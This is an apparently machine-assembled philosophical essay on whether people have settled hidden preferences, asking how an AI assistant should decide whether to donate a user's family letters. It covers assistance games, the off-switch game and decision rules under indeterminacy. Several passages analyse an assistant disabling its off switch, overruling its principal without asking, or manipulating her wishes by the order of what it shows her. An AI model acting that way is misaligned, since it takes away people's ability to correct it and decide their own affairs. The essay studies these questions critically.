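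Slovic restricts his claim to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that nobody can know what they want in all possible situations, so people have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. An earlier chapter, *Knowing What You Want* (1988), warns that when people don't know what they want, the way they are questioned can strongly shape the values they express. This matters for an assistant deciding whether to ask, because its question could influence the answer.

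### Noise and prediction

Supporters of the estimation view can also reply that the variation may be noise around a stable value, like repeated readings from an imprecise bathroom scale. The usual remedy for noise is to average many readings. But an average over different question orders depends on how often the researcher uses each order. If half the 1948 respondents had heard each question first, 55% would have agreed to admit communist reporters. If all of them had heard the communist question first, 37% would have. There is no obvious reason to treat any one mixture as neutral. Asking the communist question first isn't neutral either, because it makes people think about communism before they have thought about fairness.

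The other reply is that people are predictable. If a model can predict Mara's answer better than chance, something must make that answer predictable, but it needn't be a wish she already has.

The 1948 figures show why. Someone who knew only which question each respondent heard first could predict "no" for those who heard the communist question first and "yes" for the others, and he would be right 63% and 73% of the time respectively. With groups of equal size, he would be right in 68% of cases, compared with 55% if he predicted "yes" for everyone. The improvement comes entirely from knowing the question order, so he can predict the answers well without learning anything about what any respondent wanted beforehand.

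An assistant would normally use better evidence, such as Mara's letters, purchases and past decisions. Suppose its predictions match her later answers in 70 of 100 unconsidered cases. She may have had a wish in all 100, 30 of which the assistant misjudged. Or she may have had a wish in only 40, all of which the assistant predicted correctly, while her answers in the other 60 were as random as coin tosses and the assistant matched half of them, which also gives 40 + 30 = 70. The assistant can't tell from the score which kind of case the museum's request is.

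Predicting Mara's answers better than chance cannot show that she already had a wish about a particular question. It does count against the extreme claim that nothing about her favours any answer to any new question, because if that were true, her past behaviour would be no guide to her answers. Someone who believes the wish was there all along might also say that a hypothetical wish just means a disposition to answer in a certain way. But a respondent whose answer depended on the order of presentation had two dispositions, one for each order. Both were facts about him, and neither had a better claim to be his wish.

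### The inner rational agent

Economists have a version of this dispute. They have traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences that don't depend on context, and have judged policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. Preference reversals make it unclear which preferences to satisfy. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) use the term "preference purification" for the common response of treating the inconsistencies as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly.

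Infante and colleagues object that purification implicitly relies on an odd picture of human beings, in which an inner rational agent is trapped inside an outer psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but moods, habits and lapses of attention distort them before the person acts. Thoma (2020), discussing a later book by Sugden, considers this a powerful critique of what Sugden calls the "New Consensus" in the field.

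An assistant can easily adopt the same picture, imagining Mara without her tiredness, her grief and the effect of the museum's charming message, and expecting to find her true wish underneath. But whenever Mara decides, she will be in some mood and will think of some things before others. If those influences tip the balance, removing them all may leave nothing that favours either answer.

Not everyone who believes in latent preferences accepts this description. In *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea behind purification by distinguishing two notions of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, so appealing to it suggests an inner reasoner who reasons properly. Structural rationality concerns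 whether a person's attitudes fit together, so one can use it to speak of purified preferences without supposing that an inner reasoner already holds them.

This defence does remove the little agent, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer, because attitudes can often fit together in more than one way. An American in 1948 who wanted his own country's reporters admitted and the other side's refused could have become evenhanded by changing either opinion. Purifying his preferences in this sense would leave two candidate answers, as we would expect if the no-answer view were right.

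Some purification is harmless. If Mara said no because she had confused the museum with another one that lost a neighbour's papers, the assistant would be right to set that answer aside, because it can identify the factual mistake without first deciding what she really wants. The critique by Infante and colleagues is strongest where the only sign of a mistake is that her answers differ.

### Whether alignment needs a fact

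One might argue for a wish that was there all along by appealing to the problem of alignment. On a common understanding, an AI system is aligned with a person if it does what that person wants. If there were no fact about what people want, there would be no fact about whether a system was aligned with them, and the problem of building aligned systems would disappear. On this argument, since the problem is obviously real, there must be a fact about what people want.

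The argument works against the view that nothing is settled, but not against partial determinacy, the view that much of what a person would want is settled and some of it is not. Burning Mara's letters would determinately go against her wishes, even if it is indeterminate whether donating them would. The worst failures that people fear from AI systems are much more like burning the letters than donating them, and it is settled that those failures would go against a person's wishes.

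Partial determinacy also fits the evidence better than either extreme. On the simplest reading, nearly two thirds of the 1948 respondents would have given the same answer in either order. According to *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions*, researchers often regard people's core values as relatively stable, while the trade-offs among those values are often ill-defined. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. They report that the abstract values are long-lasting but don't determine particular choices. Mara's values may likewise be firm while the trade-off between privacy and history is unsettled.

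How settled a person's wishes are depends on the subject. Armstrong expects our positions on political issues that don't yet exist to be even less determinate than most of our present values, and he thinks the problem will grow as AI makes the world less familiar to people.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue instead that AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. There could then be a fact about whether Mara's assistant behaved as a good assistant should, even if there was none about what she would have wanted. This gives "aligned" a meaning in unsettled cases, provided people can agree on the standards and the standards cover the case.

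### Acting as if there were a wish

Whether a wish exists is a separate question from whether an assistant should behave as though it did. Someone who doubts that Mara had a wish may still want her assistant to look for one, and an epistemicist who is sure that she had one may think the search hopeless.

An assistant has good practical reasons to act as if Mara had a wish. To estimate one, it has to look at evidence about her, which makes it less likely to fall back on its own tastes or on whatever is convenient. It also has a definite method for reaching a decision. And it often can't tell whether a wish exists. If it looks for one that isn't there, it may only waste some effort, but if it wrongly decides that she has none, it may override something she cares about.

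But the search can do harm as well as take effort. Suppose the assistant replaced its probability of 0.5 with an estimate based on how people like Mara answer, and the order of the questions changed that estimate as much as it changed the answers in 1948. At 0.37, lending the letters has an expected value of 3.74 and donating has −2.6, so the assistant lends them. At 0.73, donating has 4.6 and lending has 4.46, so it gives them away for good. Mara would lose her grandmother's letters because of the order in which someone asked other people two questions, and the assistant's records would show nothing unusual about the estimate.

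An assistant that acts as if there were no wish can at least notice that it is making a choice. Armstrong asks whether the way we behave when drunk reveals our true values, and replies, "Do you want it to?" If drunk and sober values differ, giving weight to the drunk ones is a decision, which someone will probably make while sober. Choosing between Mara's tired and rested answers is also a decision, and treating the result as a discovery makes it harder for her to see and contest that decision.

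Manipulation is also a danger. If a person's later wishes depend on accidents such as what she hears first, a capable system could arrange those accidents and then satisfy the wishes it had produced. An assistant that prefers a quick donation could show Mara the museum's reading room before mentioning her grandmother's privacy. If it believed it was only measuring a wish that had been there all along, it would have no reason to check whether it had influenced her. Armstrong says this possibility led him to look for ways to stop an AI system from manipulating the values it is supposed to serve.

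## The assistant as an estimator of hidden preferences

If Mara has a wish about the letters and the assistant doesn't know it, the assistant needs a method for using evidence about her to decide what to do. The most developed method models this as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share one score but only the person knows what earns points. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to work from 2014 and 2016 that used other names for it.

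### How an assistance game works

Before anyone moves, the person's goal is drawn at random from a range of possibilities, and only the person sees it. The two players then act, step by step. After each step, both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, both players' actions and the hidden goal. The person can choose her actions based on the goal. The assistant has to rely on what it has seen so far, and it tries to maximize the expected total reward.

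In the letters case, the hidden goal is one of Mara's two candidate wishes, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. It treats her behaviour as evidence, and for this it needs a model of how a person with each wish would behave. Suppose it finds that she once sent a historian scans of some family photographs. It judges that a person who would want the letters given would do this with probability 0.8, and a person who would want them kept with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then gives:

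(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The assistant now puts the probability that she would want the letters given at 0.8, and further evidence would move it again.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles behind such games, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. All three principles assume that the preferences exist. Mara's goal is set at random before she has done or thought anything, so the estimation view is built into the rules of the game, and no result from the game could count against that view.

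Within those rules, the approach has an advantage over the usual way of training assistants, which rewards them for answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant trained on ratings can gain by fooling the raters and has little reason to ask what they meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving her and has a reason to learn more about what she wants.

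### Results where the goal is settled

Until recently, researchers had solved only toy versions of these games, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house out of blocks and an assistant helps without having seen the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. Each time either player places or removes a block, they earn a point if the change is correct and lose a point if it is wrong.

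A standard learning method failed at this because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by separating prediction from action. Their system estimates which type of block belongs at each location, predicts what the person will do next, and then searches through possible sequences of moves. It cut the number of building actions a simulated person needed from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house itself. Assistants that only learned to imitate human players built about 3%. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. After it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

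Researchers have since extended the method from blocks to conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose possible intents behind a request and score how well each fits the conversation. The assistant asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve the outcome enough to justify asking. In a simulated kitchen, it satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The system in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) adds new candidate goals as the conversation goes on and keeps a probability for each.

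These are good results, and many everyday requests resemble the kitchen experiment. Someone who avoids dairy, for example, has a definite preference that she didn't mention. But the researchers fixed the users' wishes in advance. The Minecraft players worked from a blueprint laid over the game, and each built the same house five times in a row. The kitchen's users were language models given a list of preferences to act on, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that testing with real people is an important next step.

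The Minecraft study couldn't have included a player who made up her house as she went along, because there would have been no finished house to score the blocks against. If the assistant had added a roof and she had decided she liked it, nobody could have said whether the assistant had predicted her wish or caused it.

### Why an uncertain assistant defers

Uncertainty about the goal also gives an assistant a reason to let its principal overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed this for a robot that a person can switch off. A robot that is certain of its objective generally has an incentive to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the same reasoning applies whenever a machine can hand a decision to a person.

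In the variant of the letters case where the assistant can reach Mara, suppose contacting her has no downside. The assistant has drafted an email donating the letters. It can send the email at once, show her the draft and wait, or drop the idea. Let U be how much better the donation would be for her than doing nothing, so doing nothing scores 0 and U is negative if she would want the letters kept. Mara knows U, but the assistant has only probabilities for it.

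| The assistant's move | If Mara would stop the donation | If Mara would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Send the email at once | U | U |
| Show her the draft and wait | 0 | U |
| Drop the idea | 0 | 0 |

Sending at once has the expected value of U, written E[U]. If the assistant waits and Mara chooses correctly, she allows the donation when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). The expected value of waiting is therefore E[max(U, 0)].

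For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average, E[max(U, 0)], is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Deferring to a person who chooses correctly is therefore never worse than acting or doing nothing, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

This numerical example keeps the scores of +10 and −10 for donating, leaves out the loan, and uses the probability of 0.8 that the assistant reached after finding the scans. It also simplifies the earlier scores for declining by counting doing nothing as 0 in both columns.

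Sending at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The two extra points come from the one case in five in which Mara would stop a donation she didn't want. Even an assistant that was 99% sure would gain slightly by waiting (9.9 instead of 9.8), though any appreciable effort in contacting her would cancel that gain.

The proof depends on conditions that may fail in practice. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates them: the machine's uncertainty must match the evidence, the person must choose sensibly, and the machine must have no other source of the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that a machine with another source could disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. The person and the machine may also believe different things about the world, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). For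 example, Mara might approve the donation only because she hasn't heard that the museum is about to close. Benavoli and colleagues accept that such differences undermine the guarantee.

### When the principal can make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has good evidence about what it should do, and the toddler's decision to press the switch would give it very little information.

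Adults make mistakes too. Wängberg and colleagues represent this by letting the person pick the worse option with a fixed probability. Call this probability e for Mara. If she would want the letters given (0.8), she correctly allows the donation with probability 1 − e. If she would want them kept (0.2), she allows it by mistake with probability e. Everything else scores 0. Deferring is therefore worth:

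0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−10) = 8 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than the 6 points for sending at once only if Mara's error rate, e, is below 0.2. If she errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 7 points, and the assistant should show her the draft. If she errs three times in ten, deferring is worth 5, and the assistant should send the email without showing it to her first.

The threshold of 0.2 is also the assistant's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, an assistant that favours acting should defer only if the person is less likely to make a mistake than it is. An assistant that was 95% sure would defer only to someone who erred less than one time in twenty. (With the original scores for declining, −4 and +6, the stakes are slightly unequal and the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.22.)

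An assistant that is too confident in its estimate of a person's preferences defers too little. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's utilities from 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to defer. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. It treated that estimate as certain, so deferring to a person who might err could only lower the expected utility. Making the assistant as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that an underconfident one is ineffective.

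This arithmetic is hard to fault as long as Mara has a wish. If she would misjudge that wish more often than the assistant would, then overruling her, though it sounds high-handed, would give her what she wants more often than deferring to her.

### When there is no hidden wish

Suppose nothing settles what Mara would want, because she has never weighed the letters' value to historians against her grandmother's privacy. Benavoli and colleagues describe such a person as having two utilities, each of which ranks the options on its own. When the two rankings conflict, the options are incomparable for her.

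They suppose that she combines the two utilities using a weight, and that she can't apply exactly the same weight every time. Say that donating scores +10 for history and −10 for privacy, and doing nothing scores 0 for both. If she gives history a weight of w and privacy the rest, donating is worth:

10w − 10(1 − w) = 20w − 10

At a weight of 0.55 this is +1 and she says yes, while at 0.45 it is −1 and she says no. If her weights vary evenly around one half, she will say yes about half the time. None of these answers is a mistake, because each follows from the weight she used and no weight was the correct one. When history and privacy favour the same option, she always chooses it.

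An assistant that models Mara with a single utility can't represent a conflict between two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if the weights she gives them vary only a little, her answers will look to the assistant like those of a person with one preference who sometimes answers wrongly. In the model of human error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used, people err mostly when little is at stake. Here, the answers are noisiest where the two utilities disagree most, so the assistant will find Mara least reliable on the questions where she is most torn.

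In the balanced case, her answer will disagree half the time with whichever column the assistant takes to be correct, so e is 0.5. Deferring is then worth 8 − 10 × 0.5 = 3, while sending at once is still worth 6. So the estimator donates her grandmother's letters without showing her the email, although she was available and asking carried no penalty.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude from their proof only that a robot with no uncertainty will never defer to such a person. An uncertain robot may or may not defer, depending on the numbers, and in this example a lot depends on the 0.8. If the assistant had learned only from Mara's evenly divided answers to questions like this one, it would have stayed at 0.5. Donating, deferring and doing nothing would then all score 0, and it would have no reason to overrule her. To reach 0.8, it needs other evidence, such as the photographs she sent to the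 historian or the choices of people who resemble her. If it relied on those people's choices, it would be overruling her about her own family's papers because they were less torn than she was.

A defender of the estimation view could accept all this and still defend the donation. If 0.8 is the assistant's confidence about a real wish, and Mara would report that wish no more accurately than a coin flip, she is in the toddler's position with respect to it. The defence fails if there is no such wish. Mara then has no error rate, because there is no right answer for her to miss, and the 0.8 isn't the probability of anything. The comparison between 3 and 6 therefore gives the assistant no reason to exclude her.

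The same misreading can enter much earlier, when developers train a model. They commonly require people to pick the better of two answers from a language model, then train the model to produce the kind of answer people pick. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start", because people can't say that the two answers are incomparable. That seems too sweeping, because in many pairs one answer is better. But when a pair involves a real trade-off, developers can't tell from the data whether someone was torn or careless.

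### Letting the principal say that she can't compare

To fix this, they drop the assumption that preferences are complete. The person may reply that she can't compare two options, and the assistant keeps a separate score for each of her utilities instead of adding them together. One option beats another only if it scores higher on both, which is called dominance. Donating with free copies for the family still beats plain donating, but neither donating nor doing nothing beats the other.

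An assistant can learn such preferences from data. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two hidden utilities who could select both options when neither beat the other. Their method recovered both utilities from 100 of her choices, closely enough to reproduce her pattern of choice.

With this change, they prove that deferring to a rational person is never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain about her preferences. Mara's indecision no longer counts as error, so the assistant has lost its reason to overrule her. They also expect such a robot to defer more often, because two utilities are harder to estimate than one.

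The new guarantee is weaker, however. In the original game, deferring was at least as good as anything else the robot could do. Here, the guarantee is only that nothing beats deferring on both utilities, and in a real trade-off nothing beats acting at once on both either. Donating scores +10 and −10, and neither 0 and 0 nor any other even trade-off beats that on both. Benavoli and colleagues assume that in such cases the robot remains undecided and takes no action. They also assume that the person keeps things as they are unless the new option is better. Both assumptions favour leaving the letters where they are, and neither follows from the fact that Mara can't rank the options.

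The remedy still assumes hidden facts, since the assistant now estimates two utilities instead of one. This suits a person who has firm values but no fixed way of trading them off, which research on constructed preferences suggests may be common. It suits Mara less well if she has never considered how much her grandmother's privacy matters to her, because then one of the two utilities is unsettled. The proofs also require the person and the robot to start from the same known probabilities about what the person might want. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) admit in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, an earlier version of the work, that this is unlikely in practice.

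In the main version of the letters case, the assistant can't reach Mara before midnight, so it can't defer to her. Suppose the two columns of the original table stand for her two utilities. None of the three answers beats another in both columns, so dominance doesn't rule any of them out. An assistant that is still undecided at the deadline declines by default.

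## Choosing when no wish is correct

To choose before midnight instead of declining by default, the assistant needs a rule that works even if neither column of the table is correct. Williams builds two such rules from the sharpenings, Caprice and Randomize.

### From sharpenings to two rules

Where a matter is indeterminate, Williams represents a person's state of mind as a set of pairs, one for each sharpening. Each pair consists of probabilities for her beliefs and utilities for her desires. Philosophers such as Isaac Levi had already used sets of probabilities for people whose evidence is too weak to support a single probability, for instance about the economy in a few years' time. In Williams's version, the pairs differ because the sharpenings differ.

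Suppose the assistant knows everything about Mara's life. On a sharpening where she would want the letters given, the probability that she would want this is 1, and a donation scores +10. On a sharpening where she would want them kept, that probability is 0, and a donation scores −10. The set can also include ordinary uncertainty. If the assistant thought there was a 50% chance that Mara had decided last year to give the letters away and a 50% chance that she had never thought about it, the probability that she would want them given would be 1 on the first sharpening and 0.5 on the second.

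Each column of the letters table stands for one pair. Caprice (the philosopher Brian Weatherson's name for the rule) permits any act that is best on at least one pair and forbids the rest. Donating is best in the first column, at +10, and declining is best in the second, at +6, so the assistant may do either. It may not lend the letters, because a loan is best in neither column. Whether a rule should exclude such compromises is a separate dispute.

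Caprice leaves open how to choose between donating and declining. Someone who followed it could favour the same sharpening every time. Levi's approach adds a second step, which is roughly to pick the remaining act with the better worst case. The assistant would then decline, because the worst score for declining is −4 and the worst for donating is −10.

Williams instead adds a rule called Randomize, under which one picks an act arbitrarily, with a chance equal to the share of sharpenings on which that act is best. If seven of ten sharpenings favour donating the letters, the assistant donates them with probability 0.7 and declines with probability 0.3. By contrast, an estimator with a probability of 0.7 lends the letters every time, because donating is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 and lending is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4.

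Randomize requires a way to measure the share of sharpenings. For baldness, one can at least count the places to draw the line. Nobody has a comparable way to count the admissible weightings of a grandmother's privacy against the letters' value to historians, so it is much easier to assume a figure like "seven in ten" than to find one.

Williams arrives at this inconstant behaviour by elimination. Suppose the broker makes Alpha the same offer many times, wiping Alpha's memory in between. Alpha would be treating indeterminate survival exactly like death if he always rejected the offer, however large the prize, and exactly like survival if he always accepted it. He could accept only when the prize was large enough, but Williams argues that this pattern needs either epistemicism or a theory on which truth comes in degrees, and many philosophers reject both. The remaining option is to invest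 on some occasions and not on others. Similarly, an assistant that always declined would treat an unsettled wish exactly like a settled wish to keep the letters. Williams offers the argument as a reason to explore inconstancy and doesn't claim to have proved it right.

### Choosing at random without a coin

Suppose a friend tells you to pick at random between two equally good cupcakes. Williams thinks it would be perverse to hear this as advice to toss a coin. Tossing a coin is a third act with its own utility, and if the cupcakes are tied, the toss is tied with them, so adding it doesn't help you decide. Choosing at random is a way of choosing, like choosing quickly. You take one cupcake without having been disposed beforehand to take that one.

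With the cupcakes, the distinction makes no difference to the result. With the letters, it does. Suppose the assistant lets a coin decide, donating on heads and declining on tails:

If Mara would want the letters given, the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. If she would want them kept, it is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 6 = −2.

Donating scores 10 in the first column and declining scores 6 in the second, so the toss is best in neither and Caprice forbids it. Even the loan scores higher than the toss in both columns. Yet with one sharpening on each side, an assistant that follows Randomize will donate half the time and decline half the time, the same chances the coin gives.

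The line is harder to draw for software. An assistant that follows the output of a random-number generator has tossed a coin. One that could have given either answer, and then stands by the one it gave, is closer to what Williams has in mind. Standing by the answer matters once a related decision comes up.

### A second museum asks next month

Suppose tonight's museum offers to copy the letters for Mara's family. Donating with copies scores +12 or −8, and the assistant declines, as Caprice permits. Next month, a second museum asks for the same letters without offering copies. Donating is still best on the sharpening where Mara would want them given, so Caprice, applied to this choice alone, permits it. The assistant donates the letters, which scores two points lower in both columns than accepting the first offer would have. If it made each choice by an independent fair coin flip, this would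 happen a quarter of the time.

Williams makes the same point with the broker. After Alpha invests, the broker returns and offers half the money back if Alpha will cancel the deal. Investing and then cancelling scores +5 if Alpha is Omega and −95 if he isn't. Rejecting the first offer would have scored +10 or −90, so the two steps together lose five points on every sharpening, even though each is permissible by itself.

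His remedy is to keep track of which sharpenings remain. Each act rules out the sharpenings on which a different act was best, and later choices have to be best on at least one that remains. By declining tonight, the assistant rules out the sharpening on which Mara would want the letters given. When the second museum writes, only the other sharpening remains, so the assistant has to decline again.

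Randomize then uses the remaining shares. Suppose there are ten sharpenings in all, and the second museum asks for the grandmother's notebooks, which are more private than the letters.

| What Mara would want | Number of sharpenings |
|---|---|
| Give the letters and the notebooks | 2 |
| Give the letters, keep the notebooks | 3 |
| Keep both | 5 |

Tonight, the assistant donates the letters with a chance of 5/10. If it does, five sharpenings remain, and next month it donates the notebooks with a chance of 2/5. If it keeps the letters, it keeps the notebooks too, because that is right on all five remaining sharpenings. The overall chance of donating the notebooks is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as the share of the original sharpenings on which donating them is right (two in ten). If the assistant ignored its earlier choice, it would have a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of keeping the letters but donating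 the more private notebooks, which is wrong on all ten sharpenings.

The updating can look alarming in the middle of a long series. Suppose a museum asks for 99 papers one at a time, each slightly more private than the last, so there are 100 places to draw the line. (Williams does the arithmetic for colour patches running from red to orange.) An assistant that has already released 90 papers has a 9/10 chance of releasing the 91st, compared with only 9/100 if it had been asked about that paper first. But the overall chance of releasing the 91st in the series is still 9/100, because the chance of releasing all of the first 90 is only 1/10.

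Tossing a coin rules out neither sharpening, because it doesn't favour either one. An assistant that tossed a coin tonight would have no reason next month to turn down the offer without copies. Ruling out sharpenings also depends on memory. If the assistant starts each conversation with no record of how it answered the first museum, it will pick again from the full set.

### Elga's puzzle about waiting

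The philosopher Adam Elga found a problem with these rules while commenting on an earlier version of Williams's paper. Suppose the broker adds a third option: Alpha can take a few extra dollars, worth one point, and make the same choice in five minutes. Waiting keeps both original options open, so Alpha seems to have every reason to take the money.

But Alpha knows that he follows Randomize and will later invest with probability 0.5. If he is Omega, delaying is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56. If he isn't, it is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94.

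| Alpha's choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Delay, then pick at random | +56 | −94 |

Caprice forbids delaying because it is worse than investing in the first column and worse than rejecting in the second. Yet delaying and then investing would score +101 or −99, and delaying and then rejecting would score +11 or −89, each one point better than doing the same thing at once. So the rules forbid a first step that belongs to the best course of action on every sharpening, and Williams accepts that this result is wrong.

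The simplest reply he considers is that Alpha could decide now what to do in five minutes, but this fails when the later choice depends on events that nobody plans for. In one of Williams's variations, the improved offer arrives only if something unlikely happens, such as a vote at the United Nations. An ordinary agent can't plan for everything that might happen.

Two replies seem stable to him. On the bookkeeping reply, each sharpening goes with a complete plan, but nobody has to adopt one in advance. Alpha only has to make sure that each step fits a plan he hasn't yet ruled out. Since the best plan on either sharpening begins with delay, Alpha delays. Alpha's beliefs never change, and the running score only records which plans he has ruled out by acting. This reply gives the right answer, but it abandons the usual way of explaining a rational choice by what the person believes and wants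 at the time.

On the other reply, which Williams calls mind-making, someone who acts on an indeterminate matter really does make up his mind about it, arbitrarily, and forms a new belief. Alpha assumes that he will act rationally after the delay. On the sharpening where he is Omega, acting rationally means investing, so delay is worth 100 + 1 = 101. On the other, it means rejecting the offer, so delay is worth −90 + 1 = −89. Delay is now the better option on both sharpenings. But Alpha's beliefs are odd, since he knows that there is a 50% chance he will invest, yet on each sharpening he is certain what he will do. Williams is attracted to this reply but doesn't want his whole account to depend on it.

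The philosopher Sarah Moss has worked on the related problem of how to act when one's degrees of belief are imprecise. On her account, the decision depends on which precise degree of belief the person identifies with, and the imprecise belief doesn't determine that. She compares this to a moral dilemma, in which someone torn between two duties may still side with one. An Alpha who already sided with the first column could delay and expect to invest, and the puzzle would not arise. But Moss's answer relies on a fact about the person as well as a decision rule. It is unclear what it would mean for software to identify with one weighting of Mara's values, and it is more natural to think that only Mara could.

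An assistant could easily run into Elga's puzzle. Suppose the museum offers to wait until morning and adds a benefit worth one point. An assistant that expects to pick at random tomorrow would score waiting at 3 + 1 = 4 in the first column, where donating now scores 10, and at −2 + 1 = −1 in the second, where declining now scores 6. It would therefore refuse the extra time. It should instead compare whole courses of action. Waiting and then donating scores 11 in the first column, and waiting and then declining scores 7 in the second, so it should wait whichever sharpening it uses.

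However, this result depends on the bonus for waiting. If waiting carried a one-point penalty instead, then under both rules the assistant should act tonight, even if Mara were certain to be back by breakfast. Acting at once would achieve the best possible score on each sharpening, so letting Mara decide would not improve the score. Any reason to leave the decision to her would have to come from outside these rules.

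### Settling someone else's question

Alpha settles a question about his own survival. Mara could likewise decide what to do about her grandmother's letters however she liked. But when her assistant picks, it settles a question about someone else.

The argument that the licence passes to the assistant relies on a distinction between strong and weak permission in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (Williams, 2016). An act is strongly permissible if it is all right to do it, and weakly permissible if it is not determinately wrong. On the no-answer view, it is indeterminate whether donating the letters is all right, so donating is only weakly permissible. That still protects the assistant from neutral criticism. Anyone who condemned it for donating would have to assume that Mara would have wanted the letters kept, and a neutral critic isn't entitled to assume that. The same defence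 applies whether Mara or her assistant sends the email.

Williams also applies it where other people bear the consequences. In one example, Alpha will receive some benefits and has to choose whether Omega or an unrelated person, Beta, does forced labour in return. Beta's work would be easier and last half as long. Alpha should choose Omega if he is Omega, who will at least have had the benefits, and otherwise Beta, as the lesser evil. Neither choice is determinately right, but he has to make one.

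Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes someone who may have promised at a party to vote for a candidate named Mary. The voter remembers exactly what he said, but his words were ambiguous, and he was neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. He can know all the facts and still not know whether he owes Mary his vote. Williams again proposes that the voter make up his mind, even though a duty to another person depends on the answer.

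These examples show that arbitrary choices can extend beyond one's own affairs. But Mary can't make it true that the voter promised by deciding that he did, whereas Mara can settle her own wish by deciding. If Mara reads the email at breakfast and decides that the letters should have stayed with her, she isn't a neutral critic, so the assistant's immunity doesn't cover her complaint. One could reply that she is judging the assistant by a wish she didn't have at midnight. This reply shows that the assistant didn't ignore her wishes, but not that it was entitled to make the choice.

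According to Williams, even the person who makes such a choice can't be comfortable with it. Someone else in the same position could have used the same arbitrary procedure and chosen the opposite. Each would think the other wrong, so both would have to admit that the procedure sometimes gives wrong answers. When the stakes are high, this leaves people with lasting doubt about what they did, which Williams calls angst. An assistant may not feel such doubt, but its developers would still have built something that is unreliable by its own standards.

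Caprice raises a further problem when an assistant is widely used, because it allows the same sharpening to be favoured every time. An assistant with a slight leaning towards generous replies could settle thousands of people's unsettled wishes in favour of whoever was asking, and Caprice would permit each choice. Such a leaning might just be part of a person's character, but in an assistant it would more likely reflect training. Randomize prevents the leaning from deciding these cases, which makes it more attractive for delegated choices than for personal ones, provided someone can measure the shares.

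The need for consistency also depends on who made the choice. If Mara gave the first museum the letters herself, she would be under some pressure to treat a similar request the same way. If her assistant gave them, she could turn down the next museum without contradicting herself, because she made no earlier choice. The assistant's choices should therefore bind the assistant but not her. This fits bookkeeping better than mind-making, because the record shows what the assistant did and Mara still hasn't decided.

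The best argument for delegation is that by telling the assistant to handle her correspondence, she arguably gave it the authority to fill gaps. If she had told it never to give anything away, the lack of a settled wish about the letters would not have entitled it to donate them.

### Chang's objection to arbitrary picks

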